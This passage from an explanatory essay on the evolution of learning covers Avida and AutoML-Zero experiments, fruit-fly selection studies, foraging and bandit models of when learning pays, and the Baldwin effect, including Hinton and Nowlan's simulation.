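| C | 279th | Rose by 64 points | Decrease | 305th |
| D | 548th | Rose by 50 points | None | 556th |

Learning was unlikely to evolve from the original ancestor (8%), but it was close to inevitable by the time it appeared. In lineage A, 92% of restarts from the 484th change evolved learning, although the organisms at that point could not learn and would not for another 53 changes. Chance did play the large part that Soltoggio, Stanley and Risi give it, but it did so well before the jump, through a mutation with no visible effect. That mutation made one instruction redundant, so a later mutation could replace that instruction with a useful one.

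Lineages A, B and C also learned weakly at first. In lineage A, the first learners compared the two turn numbers in a way that worked only if one was larger than the other, so they learned in about half of their lives. Twelve changes later, a mutation replaced the comparison with one that always worked.

Lineage C had a similar weak learner and then lost it. The mutation that most increased the likelihood of full learning also destroyed this partial learning, and fitness fell. It replaced a "less than" comparison with a test for equality, which later mutations turned into a reliable way to tell the two turns apart. This history fits steady optimisation poorly, because the lineage went through a period without learning before it evolved the better mechanism.

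Only lineage D evolved error correction before learning, and Ferguson and Ofria had chosen it for that reason. Evolving error correction first is therefore one route to learning among at least two. Their experiment also weakens Pontes and colleagues' suggestion that learning is rare because error recovery may score so well that learning adds too little. In Ferguson and Ofria's version, each extra point multiplied fitness by 1.25, so avoiding ten mistakes would multiply it by about nine, yet most populations still stopped at error correction. With so large a reward available, it is more likely that the necessary mutations never came together.

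With 50 restarts per ancestor, the difference between two neighbouring ancestors has a standard error of about ten points. Increases of 36 to 64 points are therefore real, although picking the largest one in each stretch exaggerates its size. The method is also biased. Escondo and Ferguson's *Summarizing Populations* compared it with restarts from an exact copy of the whole population, using strings of 20 binary digits, and found that restarting from the winner's ancestors consistently overestimated the chance of success. Such a restart fills the whole population with a promising mutant, which in the original run had to spread before it mattered. The shares in the table are therefore probably too high, and the real rise probably came somewhat later.

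### Programs that begin empty

Avida's organisms had to learn only which number meant which turn. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) evolved complete machine learning programs. Each program had three parts. Setup ran once, Predict turned an input into an answer, and Learn ran after each training example and could use the correct answer. On new examples, only Predict ran. All three parts began empty, and mutation filled them with instructions chosen from 65 operations at about high-school level, such as adding two numbers or multiplying a matrix by a vector. The list contained no derivatives, so a program that used gradient descent had to compute the gradient from these operations.

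Programs that learn are extremely rare in this space. On a simple task, fitting a straight line, about one random program in ten million beat a hand-written reference. Evolution found such programs about five times as often as random search did. On the hardest of the simple tasks, where one program in 10^12 was good enough, evolution was about 23,000 times as successful as random search. Some incomplete programs must therefore have scored better than others, so selection could favour them. For the bees, by contrast, half a mechanism usually gave no benefit.

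Whether learning evolved also depended on the number of tasks. When evolution used a single task whose answers came from a small fixed network, the programs copied that network's form and hard-coded its weights. With 100 tasks, each needing different weights, evolution produced code for backpropagation. Chalmers's rules depended on the number of tasks in a similar way.

At full scale, Real and colleagues evolved programs to tell two kinds of small picture apart. A single experiment evaluated about a trillion programs. In a blog post about the project, Real and Liang (2020) say that the first successful programs were linear models, which add up weighted inputs, and that their weights were fixed in the code. They say gradient descent appeared next, in a flawed form that evolution repaired fairly quickly, and a series of refinements followed. Those labelled on the progress chart in *AutoML-Zero*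 include better learning rates, random starting weights, normalised gradients and a model that multiplies inputs together.

An intermediate program that Real and colleagues print changes each weight by

Δw = x · (y − p/1.3)

Here x is the input, y the correct answer (0 or 1) and p the program's prediction. Without the 1.3, this would be the delta rule, which also evolved in Chalmers's runs. The 1.3 makes the program favour the answer 1. Suppose 40% of pictures with certain features belong to class 1. On average the weights stop changing when p = 1.3 × 0.4 = 0.52, so the program answers 1 for these pictures and is wrong on 60% of them. The program does learn, and changing the 1.3 could remove this bias.

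The chart runs from an accuracy of 0.5, which is guessing, to about 0.9, but does not give a figure for each step. The final tests give a rough idea of how much each stage contributed. On pictures held back from the search, the best evolved program scored 84.06%, compared with 77.65% for a hand-designed linear model trained by gradient descent and 82.22% for a two-layer network. If the first sound linear learner was about as good as the hand-designed one, discovering and repairing it accounted for roughly four fifths of the gain over guessing, and all later optimisation for the remaining fifth.

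The chart is weaker evidence than a lineage because it records the best accuracy found so far anywhere in a search that ran on 10,000 processes, which exchanged programs. Each record holder need not descend from the previous one. The chart also covers only one of 20 experiments, 13 of which produced programs that beat the hand-designed two-layer network. Real and colleagues used removal tests to confirm that the features of the best program were useful, but that program came long after the first flawed learner.

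In *Dynamics of the evolution of learning algorithms by selection* (2003), Neirotti and Caticha evolved learning programs and found that code measuring the error on a single example always spread before code that used overall performance to adjust the learning rate. This fits well with the claim that learning appears before it is optimised, since adjusting a learning rate is pure optimisation and needs an error-correcting rule to act on.

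Real and colleagues also studied optimisation separately, by starting populations with a working two-layer network and observing how it adapted to different training conditions. With only 80 training examples, a form of added noise that can prevent overfitting evolved in 8 of 30 runs, against none of 30 with 800 examples. With shorter training, a learning rate that shrinks over time evolved in all 30 runs, against 3 of 30 with longer training.

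Program search has since become much more powerful, but its best-known successes can't show how learning first arises, because they started with existing learning methods or knowledge of them. In 2023, Chen and colleagues at Google searched for better optimisers, which turn gradients into weight changes during training. They started with a standard optimiser, AdamW, and arrived at a simpler one, Lion. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, uses a language model to propose changes to a program and keeps the versions that score best. It has improved algorithms for matrix multiplication and code used to train Google's own models, but its language model had already been trained on text that explains gradient descent.

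### How much the designers supplied

Evolution in these experiments worked with supplied parts, as it did with the modulatory neurons that Soltoggio designed for the bees. AutoML-Zero came with a hand-written training loop, in which a function called Learn ran after every example, received the correct answer and could change the numbers that Predict used. Under those rules, a few lines that change a weight in roughly the right direction are enough for learning, so it is unsurprising that a weak learner came first.

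Avida's designers supplied less, and Pontes and colleagues tested whether some of it mattered. When they cut each organism's memory from 26 numbers to two, the minimum for the task, relearning evolved about as often as before. When they removed the instruction for stepping back, organisms evolved an equivalent from other instructions, and many still finished the trail by learning or by error recovery. The link between a mistake and a change in behaviour also had to evolve, but it helped that sensing an empty location always returned −1, so a mistake produced the same signal in every generation.

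The claim that learning appears before it is optimised holds best for three of Ferguson and Ofria's four lineages and for AutoML-Zero, where a faulty learner came before a sound one. It fails for the Avida lineage in which one mutation produced a nearly perfect learner. For the bees, it remains a plausible reading of a fitness curve, because nobody has published tests of the first learners.

The claim also leaves out the improvement in inborn behaviour that came before learning. This happened in all of Pontes and colleagues' lineages, in AutoML-Zero's fixed-weight models, and in the bees that evolved an inborn avoidance of grey ground. In Avida, that earlier improvement produced both the reflex from which learning evolved and the non-learners that most populations never evolved beyond.

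## In which environments does evolution favour learning over inborn behaviour?

Evolution favours learning when conditions differ from those the parents met but stay steady long enough for an individual to use what it learns. The behavioural ecologist David Stephens set out this argument in *Change, Regularity, and Value in the Evolution of Animal Learning* (1991). Change alone is not enough, although people often explain learning as an adaptation to a changing world. *On the Evolution of Learning* describes the extreme case, an environment in which past and present carry no information about the future. An individual there has nothing to learn, so selection will not favour learning if it has any fitness disadvantage.

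Stephens therefore distinguished two kinds of predictability: how well conditions in one generation predict those in the next, and how well conditions early in a life predict those later in that life.

| | Conditions hold through a life | Conditions shift unpredictably during a life |
|---|---|---|
| **Same in every generation** | Inborn behaviour | An inborn preference for whatever is best on average |
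| **Different between generations** | Learning | Nothing reliable to inherit or to learn |

The turn signals on Pontes and colleagues' nutrient trails belong in the lower left cell, because the program picked new signals for each lifetime and kept them constant throughout it.

### A life of 100 trials

Suppose a life consists of 100 trials, and on each trial an animal chooses between two options, one worth 1 point and the other worth 0. The better option stays the same for the whole life. A learner picks at random for its first 10 trials and then sticks with the better option. It loses 5 points on average and finishes with 95. (With rewards this clear, one look would be enough. The ten trials stand for a task that takes some practice.)

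An animal with an inborn habit earns 100 if the habit suits its generation and 0 if it doesn't. If the habit is wrong in a fraction e of generations, the animal earns 100(1 − e) on average. Learning wins when

95 > 100(1 − e), that is, when e > 5%

If a learner spends s of the T trials in its life sampling, the threshold is s/(2T). With ten trials of sampling, the threshold is 10% in a life of 50 trials and 0.5% in a life of 1,000. Long-lived animals should therefore learn things that short-lived ones inherit.

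Now suppose the better option also switches during life, and the learner notices each switch at once and samples again for ten trials. Suppose too that the two options are equally likely to be better at birth, so a fixed habit averages 50.

| Phases in a life | Trials per phase | Learner | Fixed habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 95 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 90 | 50 |
| 4 | 25 | 80 | 50 |
| 5 | 20 | 75 | 50 |
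| 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 |

With ten phases, the learner spends its whole life sampling and does no better than the habit. In both the T-maze and the bees' field, the reward usually stayed in place for about 50 trips or flights, so these tasks were far from this limit.

### How long an inborn habit stays wrong

The fraction e depends partly on selection, because after the better option changes, the old habit is wrong only until the population has replaced it. If conditions change every k generations and the replacement takes d generations, e is roughly d/k. With d = 10, the break-even point is a change every 200 generations. Selection favours learning when changes are more frequent, such as every 100 generations (e is about 10%), and the inborn habit when they are rarer, such as every 1,000 generations (e is about 1%).

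There is a limit to how short selection can make d. Suppose one individual in 1,000 already has the habit that suits the new conditions, and it leaves two offspring for every one that the others leave. After about ten generations, individuals with the habit make up half the population. From then on, the population lags about ten doublings behind one that had the right habit from the start. Picking out one type from 1,000 also takes about ten bits of information, since 2^10 is 1,024. In this simple case the population loses one doubling of growth for each bit it gains, a relationship that the geneticist Motoo Kimura derived in 1961.

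McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency of information gain by natural selection*, tested Kimura's model on populations of the bacterium *E. coli* and found that it did not fit. They replaced Kimura's measure of lost growth with regret, a quantity from computational learning theory. Regret compares an evolving lineage with a reference population that meets the same sequence of environments but keeps a fixed mix of types. This separates the loss that any fixed mix would suffer in a changing world from the extra loss caused by selection working gradually. They proved that the information a population gains cannot exceed its regret, however the environment changes, and their experiments agreed with this bound.

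So a population always loses some growth when it evolves a new inborn habit. McGee and colleagues also found that selection gains information more efficiently in variable environments than comparable processes do. This favours inborn behaviour, because selection wastes little of the information that differences in survival and reproduction provide. But a lineage still loses growth again after every change that makes its stored information out of date. The study did not compare selection with individuals that learn during their lives, so it puts a limit on how well inborn behaviour can keep up but does not show when learning would do better.

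### Flies and bitter fruit

Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, report a consensus that the predictability and timescale of change are crucial to when learning evolves. They add that testing this directly has been difficult. Comparing living species requires assumptions about their past environments that often cannot be verified. With fruit flies, researchers can avoid this problem by controlling the environment in a laboratory for dozens of generations.

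Kawecki's *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning* describes one such experiment, in which Mery and Kawecki gave flies two surfaces to lay eggs on, one flavoured with orange and the other with pineapple. For three hours, one surface also contained quinine, which tastes bitter to flies but has no smell they can detect. The flies then got fresh surfaces without quinine, and the experimenters bred the next generation only from eggs laid on the flavour that had not been bitter. The bitter flavour alternated between generations, so an inborn preference for either flavour would be wrong every other generation. At the start, the flies showed no detectable learning in this test. Within two dozen generations, all the selected populations learned robustly, while the unselected controls still showed no detectable learning. The controls could reach similar scores with enough training, so selection had improved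 an ability that the flies already had.

This is close to the best possible case for learning, because the flavours alternate and the signal is reliable. In intermediate cases, the outcome depends on p, the fraction of generations in which the same action is best, and q, the chance that a fly's experience points to the right action. A fly that always takes the usually best action is right with probability p, and a fly that always follows its experience is right with probability q, so evolution favours learning only when q is greater than p. If orange is best in 80% of generations and experience is right 70% of the time, a fly should ignore its experience, even though orange is the wrong choice in one generation in five.

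Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, tested this kind of prediction. They varied how fixed the best action was (p) and how reliable experience was (q), and let fly populations evolve for 30 generations. According to Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009), in *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, the doctoral thesis behind the work, the interaction of the two variables determined where learning evolved. This is stronger evidence than the evolution of learning in one changing environment, because it also tests the conditions under which learning should not evolve.

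A second experiment in the thesis varied the reliability of smells and colours separately over 40 generations. Flies from environments with reliable smells learned better about smells than about colours, and flies from environments with reliable colours did the opposite. The environment therefore influences what animals learn about as well as whether they learn. The evolved flies can't be tested further, because Dunlap's laboratory lost them when the pandemic closed its building, according to its website, Cognition on the Wing.

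### Foragers with a movable peak

Computer models can vary the pace of change far more widely. *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments* (Kozielska and Weissing, 2024) simulates 1,000 foragers that judge food by a cue such as colour. The possible cues lie on a circle, and food quality forms a bell-shaped peak somewhere on it. Each forager uses a network of ten neurons to predict quality from the cue.

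A life lasts 500 steps and begins with a learning period. At each learning step the forager meets one random cue, predicts the quality, and finds out the true value. It then corrects four of its weights with the delta rule, the rule that evolved in Chalmers's runs. After the learning period it only forages, picking the item it rates best out of five. It leaves offspring in proportion to the energy it collects. The only disadvantage of learning in the model is that it leaves less time for eating.

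The peak moved every generation, every 10 generations or every 100, by a small, medium or large distance. Kozielska and Weissing first prevented some populations from learning. When the peak moved a short distance every 100 generations, foragers in these populations chose almost as well as learners and collected more energy, because they lost no time to learning. When it moved a long distance every generation, they did no better than random choice, which yields about 41% of the best available quality.

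In the 500-step life, learning is worthwhile even if it improves choices only slightly. When the peak moved every generation, populations that could evolve the length of the learning period settled at around 17 steps. A forager that gives up 17 of its 500 steps to learn roughly breaks even if its choices improve from 41% to 42.4% of the best. With a life of only 50 steps, its choices would have to reach 62%. Accordingly, learning evolved less often in simulations with a 50-step life, and where it did evolve, the learning period was shorter but took up a larger share of life.

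How fast and how far the peak moved strongly affected whether learning persisted, but hardly affected how long learners spent learning or how large their corrections were. Kozielska and Weissing call this surprising and contrast it with earlier models. The 100-trial example may explain it, because the learner earns 95 points whatever the value of e, which affects only what the inborn habit earns. In the simulations, too, populations that learned efficiently stopped tracking the peak genetically and relied on learning alone.

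They found that learning evolved less readily when only a narrow range of cues signalled good food, although they had also expected it to matter more in that case, since mistakes are then more serious. With the narrowest peak, about 80% of random cues lie so far from it that the food is worth less than a seventh of the best, and nearly all of those cues give the forager very little information about where the peak is. Knowledge can therefore be valuable in an environment that gives an animal too little information to acquire it.

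These simulations are better evidence about when selection keeps learning than about when learning first evolves. If the learning period can evolve while the network is still random, it tends to shrink to zero before the network can benefit from it. To avoid this, Kozielska and Weissing fixed the period at 20 steps for the first 10,000 generations, then let it evolve. In the borderline environments, though, some populations lost learning and later evolved it again.

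*A neural network model for the evolution of reconstructive social learning* extends the same task to foragers that can also learn from others. The simulations largely matched the expectation that no learning would evolve in stationary worlds, individual learning would evolve where conditions change so fast that the previous generation's knowledge is out of date, and some social learning would evolve in between.

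Flexibility doesn't always evolve, even in environments that reward it. In *The Evolutionary Origins of Phenotypic Plasticity*, Lalejini and Ofria (2016) used Avida to study organisms that could evolve to express different traits under different conditions. This kind of flexibility need not involve memory. They varied the mutation rate and the rate of environmental change, and under every combination some populations failed to evolve flexibility and relied on new mutations to keep up. In the lineages that did evolve it, fixed traits tended to come first, and imprecise flexibility often came before the best form.

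### Lives too short to learn

An animal may do best with an inborn habit even when learning would reveal something valuable. Lange and Sprekeler (2020) worked this out in *Learning Not to Learn* for a choice between two slot machines. One always pays 0. The other's average payoff is fixed within a life but varies between lives, following a bell curve centred on −1 with standard deviation σp. Each payoff varies around that average with standard deviation σl. A large σp means lives differ a lot, and a large σl means one try reveals little.

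An agent that tries the uncertain machine n times in a life of T plays, and then keeps whichever machine looks better, expects to earn

−n + (T − n)·G

G is the average payoff per play after the trial period, counting 0 for every life in which the agent goes back to the safe machine. The inborn habit of always playing the safe machine earns 0, so exploring has to earn more than 0. The formula gives these results.

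| Spread between lives (σp) | Noise in each payoff (σl) | Plays in a life | Best number of tries | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 1 | 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1,000 | about 17 | about 42 |

In the second row, the uncertain machine is better in only 2% of lives, so it isn't worth checking. In the third row, it is better in 16% of lives, as in the first, but finding out in a given life takes too many losing plays. The same machine is worth exploring if the lifetime is ten times as long. Lange and Sprekeler conclude that inborn behaviour should cover things that always work and things that take too long to learn.

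They then trained recurrent networks on the same choice. Gradient descent stood in for evolution, adjusting the weights over many simulated lives, and within a life a network could remember only through its activity. As the theory predicted, the trained networks fell into two groups, and the boundary between them shifted with lifetime. Networks on one side explored and then chose, while those on the other always played the safe machine, even in lives where the alternative was better.

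Close to the boundary, the outcome depended on a network's random starting point. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks that differed only in this starting point, under conditions where learning was slightly better. Some learned to explore, and others never tried the uncertain machine. Both strategies are peaks in the landscape, with worse strategies between them, much like "always left" and reward-tracking in the T-maze.

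The pattern also appeared in a small grid world with three rewards. The smallest was always in the same place, while the medium and large ones changed location between lives, with 5 and 11 possible locations respectively. Networks trained on short lives walked straight to the small reward over and over. Those trained on longer lives searched for the medium reward, and those trained on the longest lives searched for the large one. Each network did worse when its life was longer or shorter than the lives it had trained on, so its behaviour did not adjust to a new lifespan.

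Noise also affects how an evolved learner behaves. The bees of Niv and colleagues evolved to adapt rapidly when the nectar in the flowers changed, but they also avoided risk, preferring a steady flower to a variable one. To see why, suppose a simplified bee remembers only its last visit to each colour. Blue always gives 0.5, and yellow gives 1 or 0 with equal chance. After one empty yellow flower, the bee goes to blue and never comes back, although both colours give the same amount of nectar on average. Relying on recent experience helps when flowers change, but it also makes a bee mistake bad luck for change. Niv and colleagues found the same aversion in bees that had evolved in a world without risk, so it came from the learning rule and not from selection for caution.

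### What learners are born with

Learning may change which inborn traits are best, an effect that a simple comparison between a learner and an inborn habit leaves out. For this reason, Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila*, object to treating behaviour as either learned or innate. In stable worlds, learned behaviour may eventually become inborn (genetic assimilation). Bennati, Aguilar and Helbing (2017), in *How intelligence can change the course of evolution*, found a different outcome in a world with alternating seasons.

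The agents forage for two kinds of food, and the season determines which kind is available. Each agent inherits an aptitude a between 0 and 1. An aptitude of 1 makes it expert at one food and hopeless at the other, and 0.5 makes it mediocre at both. Agents that could not learn evolved towards the extremes, splitting the population into two groups of specialists. Learners, which could shift their skill during life, evolved intermediate aptitudes under the same seasonal conditions.

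A mathematical model in the same paper explains the difference. With both foods equally common, the fitness of an agent that can shift its skill by δ in either direction is

W = ½·min(1, a + δ)^q + ½·min(1, 1 − a + δ)^q − c·δ

The exponent q sets the advantage of specialising, and c sets the penalty for plasticity. When q = 2 and c = 0.2, a specialist with a = 1 scores 0.5 without learning (δ = 0), and a generalist with a = 0.5 scores 0.25, the lowest of any inborn aptitude. With δ = 0.5, the generalist can become expert at either food and scores 0.9, the highest of any inborn aptitude, while the born specialist scores only 0.525.

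With δ = 0.2, the best aptitudes are 0.8 and 0.2, so learners with a limited range should still be born partly specialised. Bennati and colleagues treat δ as a measure of how fast an agent learns compared with how long a season lasts, so this applies to agents that have time to adjust only a little, while agents that can adjust fully should start in the middle. The model gives every agent its best skill for each food straight away and represents slow learning only as a smaller δ. This keeps the algebra manageable but leaves out the mistakes an agent makes while it adjusts.

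### What learning costs

Penalties for mistakes do not always make learning less attractive. If every wrong choice in the 100-trial life loses an extra point, the learner loses about five extra points and the wrong inborn habit loses 100, so the threshold stays at 5%. Deadly mistakes, such as walking off a cliff, do favour inborn behaviour. If each wrong choice kills with a probability of 10%, the learner has only about a 60% chance of surviving its ten trials of sampling, and it averages about 58 points. An inborn habit then does better unless it is wrong in more than 42% of generations.

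The machinery for learning also uses energy whether or not an animal has anything to learn. The human brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but accounts for about 20% of the body's energy use at rest, and in infants the share can reach 50%, according to Kawecki. If carrying this machinery takes away a further 3 points out of 100, the threshold rises from 5% to 8%.

Such drawbacks appeared even in the selected flies, whose brains are tiny. Females from the populations bred for better learning had lives 15% shorter than the controls, and males 10% shorter. Conversely, *Learning ability and longevity* (2008) reports that flies bred for long life learned almost 40% worse when young, a difference that disappeared with age. Shorter life may matter little in nature, where flies seldom grow old.

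A weakness in youth probably matters more. Mery and Kawecki raised larvae from each population with larvae of a white-eyed strain on too little food. Control larvae made up about 80% of the survivors in their mixtures, while larvae from the learning populations made up only about 55% in theirs. Flies bred to develop on very poor food also became worse learners as adults. Under good conditions, the populations did not differ in how many eggs produced adults, how fast the flies developed or how many eggs young females laid, so the drawbacks of better learning show up only when food is short or the flies grow old.

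These flies could already learn, so the measurements show the disadvantages of learning better, but not those the first learner would have faced. They also suggest why wild flies learn less well than they could. Selection in the laboratory improved learning within two dozen generations, using genetic variation that already existed. Kawecki's explanation is that in nature the benefit of better learning may have been too small to outweigh the disadvantages.

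## How can learning guide evolution when the world stays the same?

In a world that never changes, the right inborn habit is better than learning, but that habit has to evolve first. Papineau points out that if a behaviour has several components that depend on separate genes, and brings no advantage until all of them are in place, it is hard to see how selection could favour it. The simulated bees faced the same difficulty with the parts of a learning mechanism.

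In a population that can already learn, an individual born with most of the behaviour may be able to learn the rest, so an incomplete set of genes for it becomes useful. If learning also has drawbacks, individuals that need to learn less will do better, and over many generations the behaviour may become inborn. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect.

### Three authors in one year

In the 1890s, followers of Lamarck argued that natural selection could not build a complex instinct, because a partly formed instinct is useless, and that instincts must be habits that parents had passed on to their young. The American psychologist James Mark Baldwin replied in *A New Factor in Evolution* (1896) that intelligence supplies the missing part. In his example, a creature holds objects with its thumb and fingers on the same side. Some individuals discover how to press the thumb against the fingers,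 and this grip is so useful that all the young without it die. The survivors are those able to learn or imitate it. None of them has the grip by instinct, but learning keeps the species alive long enough for inborn variations in that direction to appear and accumulate.

According to Cattell, in *Review of "A New Factor in Evolution" by James Mark Baldwin*, Baldwin, the palaeontologist Henry Fairfield Osborn and the English psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan learned during Lloyd Morgan's visit to America that they had independently reached similar conclusions. A dispute over priority followed. Griffiths, in *Beyond the Baldwin Effect*, reports that Osborn published first, by eleven days, while Baldwin pointed to a talk he had given in January 1896. Baldwin also noted that he had used his name for the process, "organic selection", in an 1895 book, but this was misleading because the phrase there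 meant the way an individual picks out its successful movements by trial and error.

Baldwin got the credit in the end because the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson named the effect after him in 1953. Simpson split it into three steps, which Radick quotes in *The Baldwin Effect and the Potentialities for Thoughtful Darwinism around 1900*. First, individuals acquire useful changes that they cannot pass on. Second, genetic variants with similar effects occur in the population. Third, selection spreads those variants. Simpson thought the effect was possible and might have happened, but made no great difference to evolutionary theory. Griffiths thinks he was probably right.

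### What the offspring inherit

Nothing that an individual learns enters its genes. Suppose the animals of some species need ten days on average to learn to open a kind of nut. On Lamarck's view, a parent's practice would reduce the number of days its young need. On Baldwin's view, the practice doesn't change what the young inherit, but some animals need eight days and others twelve for genetic reasons. The eight-day learners eat sooner and leave more offspring, so after enough generations the average falls to eight, then to five, and perhaps to zero. The two processes would look the same to someone who saw only the first and last generations. Radick quotes Lloyd Morgan as saying that the learned changes are not the parents of the inherited ones, only their "foster-parents or nurses".

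*How to Shift Bias* (Turney) separates the process into two parts. First, learning lets individuals with a partial instinct survive and reproduce, which can speed up evolution. Second, learning has disadvantages, so in a stable world selection favours individuals that need less of it. A population may go through the first part and not the second. If learning has almost no disadvantages, there is little selection for replacing it with instinct, and if the world keeps changing, an inborn version goes out of date.

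### Flies with a missing vein

The best-known laboratory experiment on an acquired trait becoming inborn did not involve learning. In *Genetic Assimilation of an Acquired Character*, Waddington (1953) worked with wild fruit flies from Edinburgh, whose wings have a small crosswise vein near the back. When he kept pupae at 40°C for four hours, about a third of the adults emerged with this vein broken or missing. No fly from an untreated pupa had the defect.

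Waddington heated pupae in every generation and bred one line only from flies that had lost the vein. By the twentieth generation, 98% of the heated flies in this line lacked it. In a second line he bred only from flies that had kept the vein, and the share without it fell to 7% at its lowest. He also checked some unheated flies from the first line in each generation. None lacked the vein in the first thirteen generations, a few did in the fourteenth, and 1–2% did by the sixteenth. He bred from these flies and obtained four lines in which between 67% and 95% of flies lacked the vein without heating, at an ordinary 25°C.

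Waddington called the process genetic assimilation. He proposed that many genes each push a little towards losing the vein, and that the vein disappears only when the total push passes a threshold. To use invented numbers, suppose the threshold is 10, the flies' totals average 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and heating adds 4.6. Then 34% of heated flies pass the threshold, and practically no unheated ones do. If selection raises the average total to 8, more than 99% of heated flies pass, and so do 2% of unheated ones. If it raises the average to 11, most flies lose the vein without any heat.

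In this account, heating made hidden genetic differences visible, which allowed Waddington to select among them. He thought new mutations were an unlikely explanation because the flies responded to selection at once and the final lines differed from the original stock in several genes. The experiment supports the claim that a trait can begin as a response to the environment and become inborn without Lamarckian inheritance. It does not show that this happens in nature, because losing the vein did not help the flies and Waddington chose which ones bred.

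### Twenty genes and a thousand guesses

Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, turned Baldwin's argument into a small simulation. Each agent has a neural network with 20 possible connections, and only one arrangement of them is useful. Each connection has its own gene, which can be right, wrong or learnable. A right or wrong gene fixes the connection correctly or incorrectly for life, while a learnable gene lets the agent set the connection during its lifetime.

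The agent learns by guessing. On each try it sets all its switches at random, and if the whole network is now correct, it recognises this and stops. It gets up to 1,000 tries. If it succeeds after i tries, its fitness is

F = 1 + 19 × (1000 − i)/1000

An agent born with 20 right genes needs no tries and scores 20. One that succeeds after 200 tries scores 16.2, and one that never succeeds scores 1. An agent with even one wrong gene can never succeed, so it scores 1 however many of its other genes are right.

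The population has 1,000 agents. The program picks parents with probability proportional to their fitness, and each child combines genes from two parents. The child inherits a learnable gene as learnable, even if the parent had found the correct setting.

Without learnable genes, there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, combinations of right and wrong genes, and only one scores more than 1. A thousand agents over 50 generations make 50,000 attempts, which gives them a less than 5% chance of producing the right combination. Hinton and Nowlan's runs without learning never solved the problem.

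In the runs with learning, each gene in the first generation had a 25% chance of being right, a 25% chance of being wrong and a 50% chance of being learnable. The chance that an agent has no wrong genes is 0.75^20, or 0.3%, so only about three of the thousand agents can find the right setting. A typical one has seven right genes and 13 learnable ones, so it has to find one setting out of 2^13, or 8,192, and succeeds within 1,000 tries about 11% of the time. An agent with only ten learnable genes and no wrong ones has to find one setting out of 1,024, and succeeds about 62% of the time.

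Adding up all the cases, there is a 43% chance that at least one agent in the first generation finds the answer, compared with 0.1% for a thousand agents without learning. Hinton and Nowlan claim that a learning trial can help the search almost as much as a new organism, which is roughly right. The first generation makes about a million learning trials and contains on average 0.56 agents that succeed, while a million new organisms without learning would contain on average 0.95 born with the answer. A trial is therefore a little more than half as useful to the search as a birth, and for most animals it takes far less time and energy.

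Once an agent succeeds, its genes spread. In Turney's account of the simulation, wrong genes soon disappeared, and after 50 generations about 55% of genes were right and 45% learnable. By then the population had found the right combination, and an agent with 11 right genes and nine learnable ones scored 11.6 on average.

Without learning, the main obstacle is finding the first perfect agent. Hinton and Nowlan also argue that, without learning, even a perfect agent would leave less than one perfect child on average because mating would break up its genes, but this is doubtful. In a population where everyone else scores 1, an agent that scores 20 takes part in about 39 of the next 1,000 matings. If each child takes one end of the gene string from one parent and the rest from the other, about one in 19 of these children is also perfect, even when the mates' genes are random. That gives about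 two perfect children, which is enough to spread. Fontanari and Santos (2017) found in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect* that perfect agents can take over without learning once one has appeared.

### A slope around the needle

People often summarise this result by saying that learning smooths the fitness landscape. Without learnable genes, the landscape in the simulation is a plain at height 1 with a single spike of height 20, and nothing on the plain indicates where the spike is. Learning turns the spike into a hill, because an agent's fitness now depends on what it can reach by learning from its starting point. The following averages come from the fitness formula, for agents with no wrong genes.

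| Learnable genes | Chance of finding the answer | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 1.01 |
| 13 | 11% | 2.1 |
| 10 | 62% | 7.9 |
| 9 | 86% | 11.6 |
| 5 | Nearly 100% | 19.4 |
| 1 | 100% | 19.96 |
| 0 | Born with it | 20 |

Replacing any learnable gene with a right one now raises fitness, so selection can favour each right gene separately, rather than only all 20 together. Houghton (2024) writes in *Cooperation as well as learning* that learning gives value to a partial set of the required genes, which would otherwise be useless. Hinton and Nowlan compare this search to looking for a needle in a haystack while somebody tells you when you are getting close.

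The slope helps only agents with no wrong genes, though. An agent with 19 right genes and one wrong gene scores 1, the same as an agent with 20 wrong genes. The number of agents on the slope at the start depends on the initial mix of genes, and three in a thousand was enough. If 40% of genes had been wrong at the start instead of 25%, the expected number would have been 0.04 in a thousand, and the first generation would almost certainly have had no agents on the slope.

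Smoothing also matters only where the fitness landscape is rough. Hinton and Nowlan say they deliberately chose an extreme case. If natural landscapes already have gentle slopes leading to good designs, selection can climb them without learning, and the Baldwin effect is of little interest. Biologists who doubt that natural landscapes are like this have more reason to care about it. The simulation cannot settle the question, because its landscape was an assumption.

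It also doesn't explain how learning arises. From the first generation, every agent with a learnable gene could try out settings and recognise success. Hinton and Nowlan accept in a footnote that the ability to recognise success has to exist before the Baldwin effect can start. In the terms used for the bees, the effect begins after the discovery of learning, and it explains how a population that can already learn may find other things faster.

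### The genes that stay learnable

After 50 generations, 45% of the genes still needed learning, even though right genes are better than learnable ones. This is partly because the pressure to replace learnable genes weakens as the population improves, since a few guesses are enough to set the last few switches. Hinton and Nowlan noticed this themselves. The last rows of the table show the effect. Going from nine learnable genes to eight raises an agent's average fitness from 11.6 to 15.2, a gain of almost a third, while going from one to none raises it from 19.96 to 20, a gain of 0.2%.

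But the pressure at nine learnable genes is strong, so it cannot be the whole explanation. Harvey took up the question in 1993, and Turney reports what he found. Fifty generations were too few. In a run of 500 generations, the share of learnable genes continued to fall, though it never reached zero, because mutation kept producing new ones. Hinton and Nowlan's own version had no mutation, so if every agent happened to end up with a learnable gene at the same position, nothing could put a right one there. (Fontanari and Santos go further and argue that the original simulation showed only that selection favours learning.)

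Over Harvey's longer run, the share of learnable genes rose at first and then declined, as we would expect from Baldwin's argument. Learnable genes help an agent while wrong genes are common, but once the wrong genes have gone, an agent does better if it is born with the right ones.

### How much to leave open

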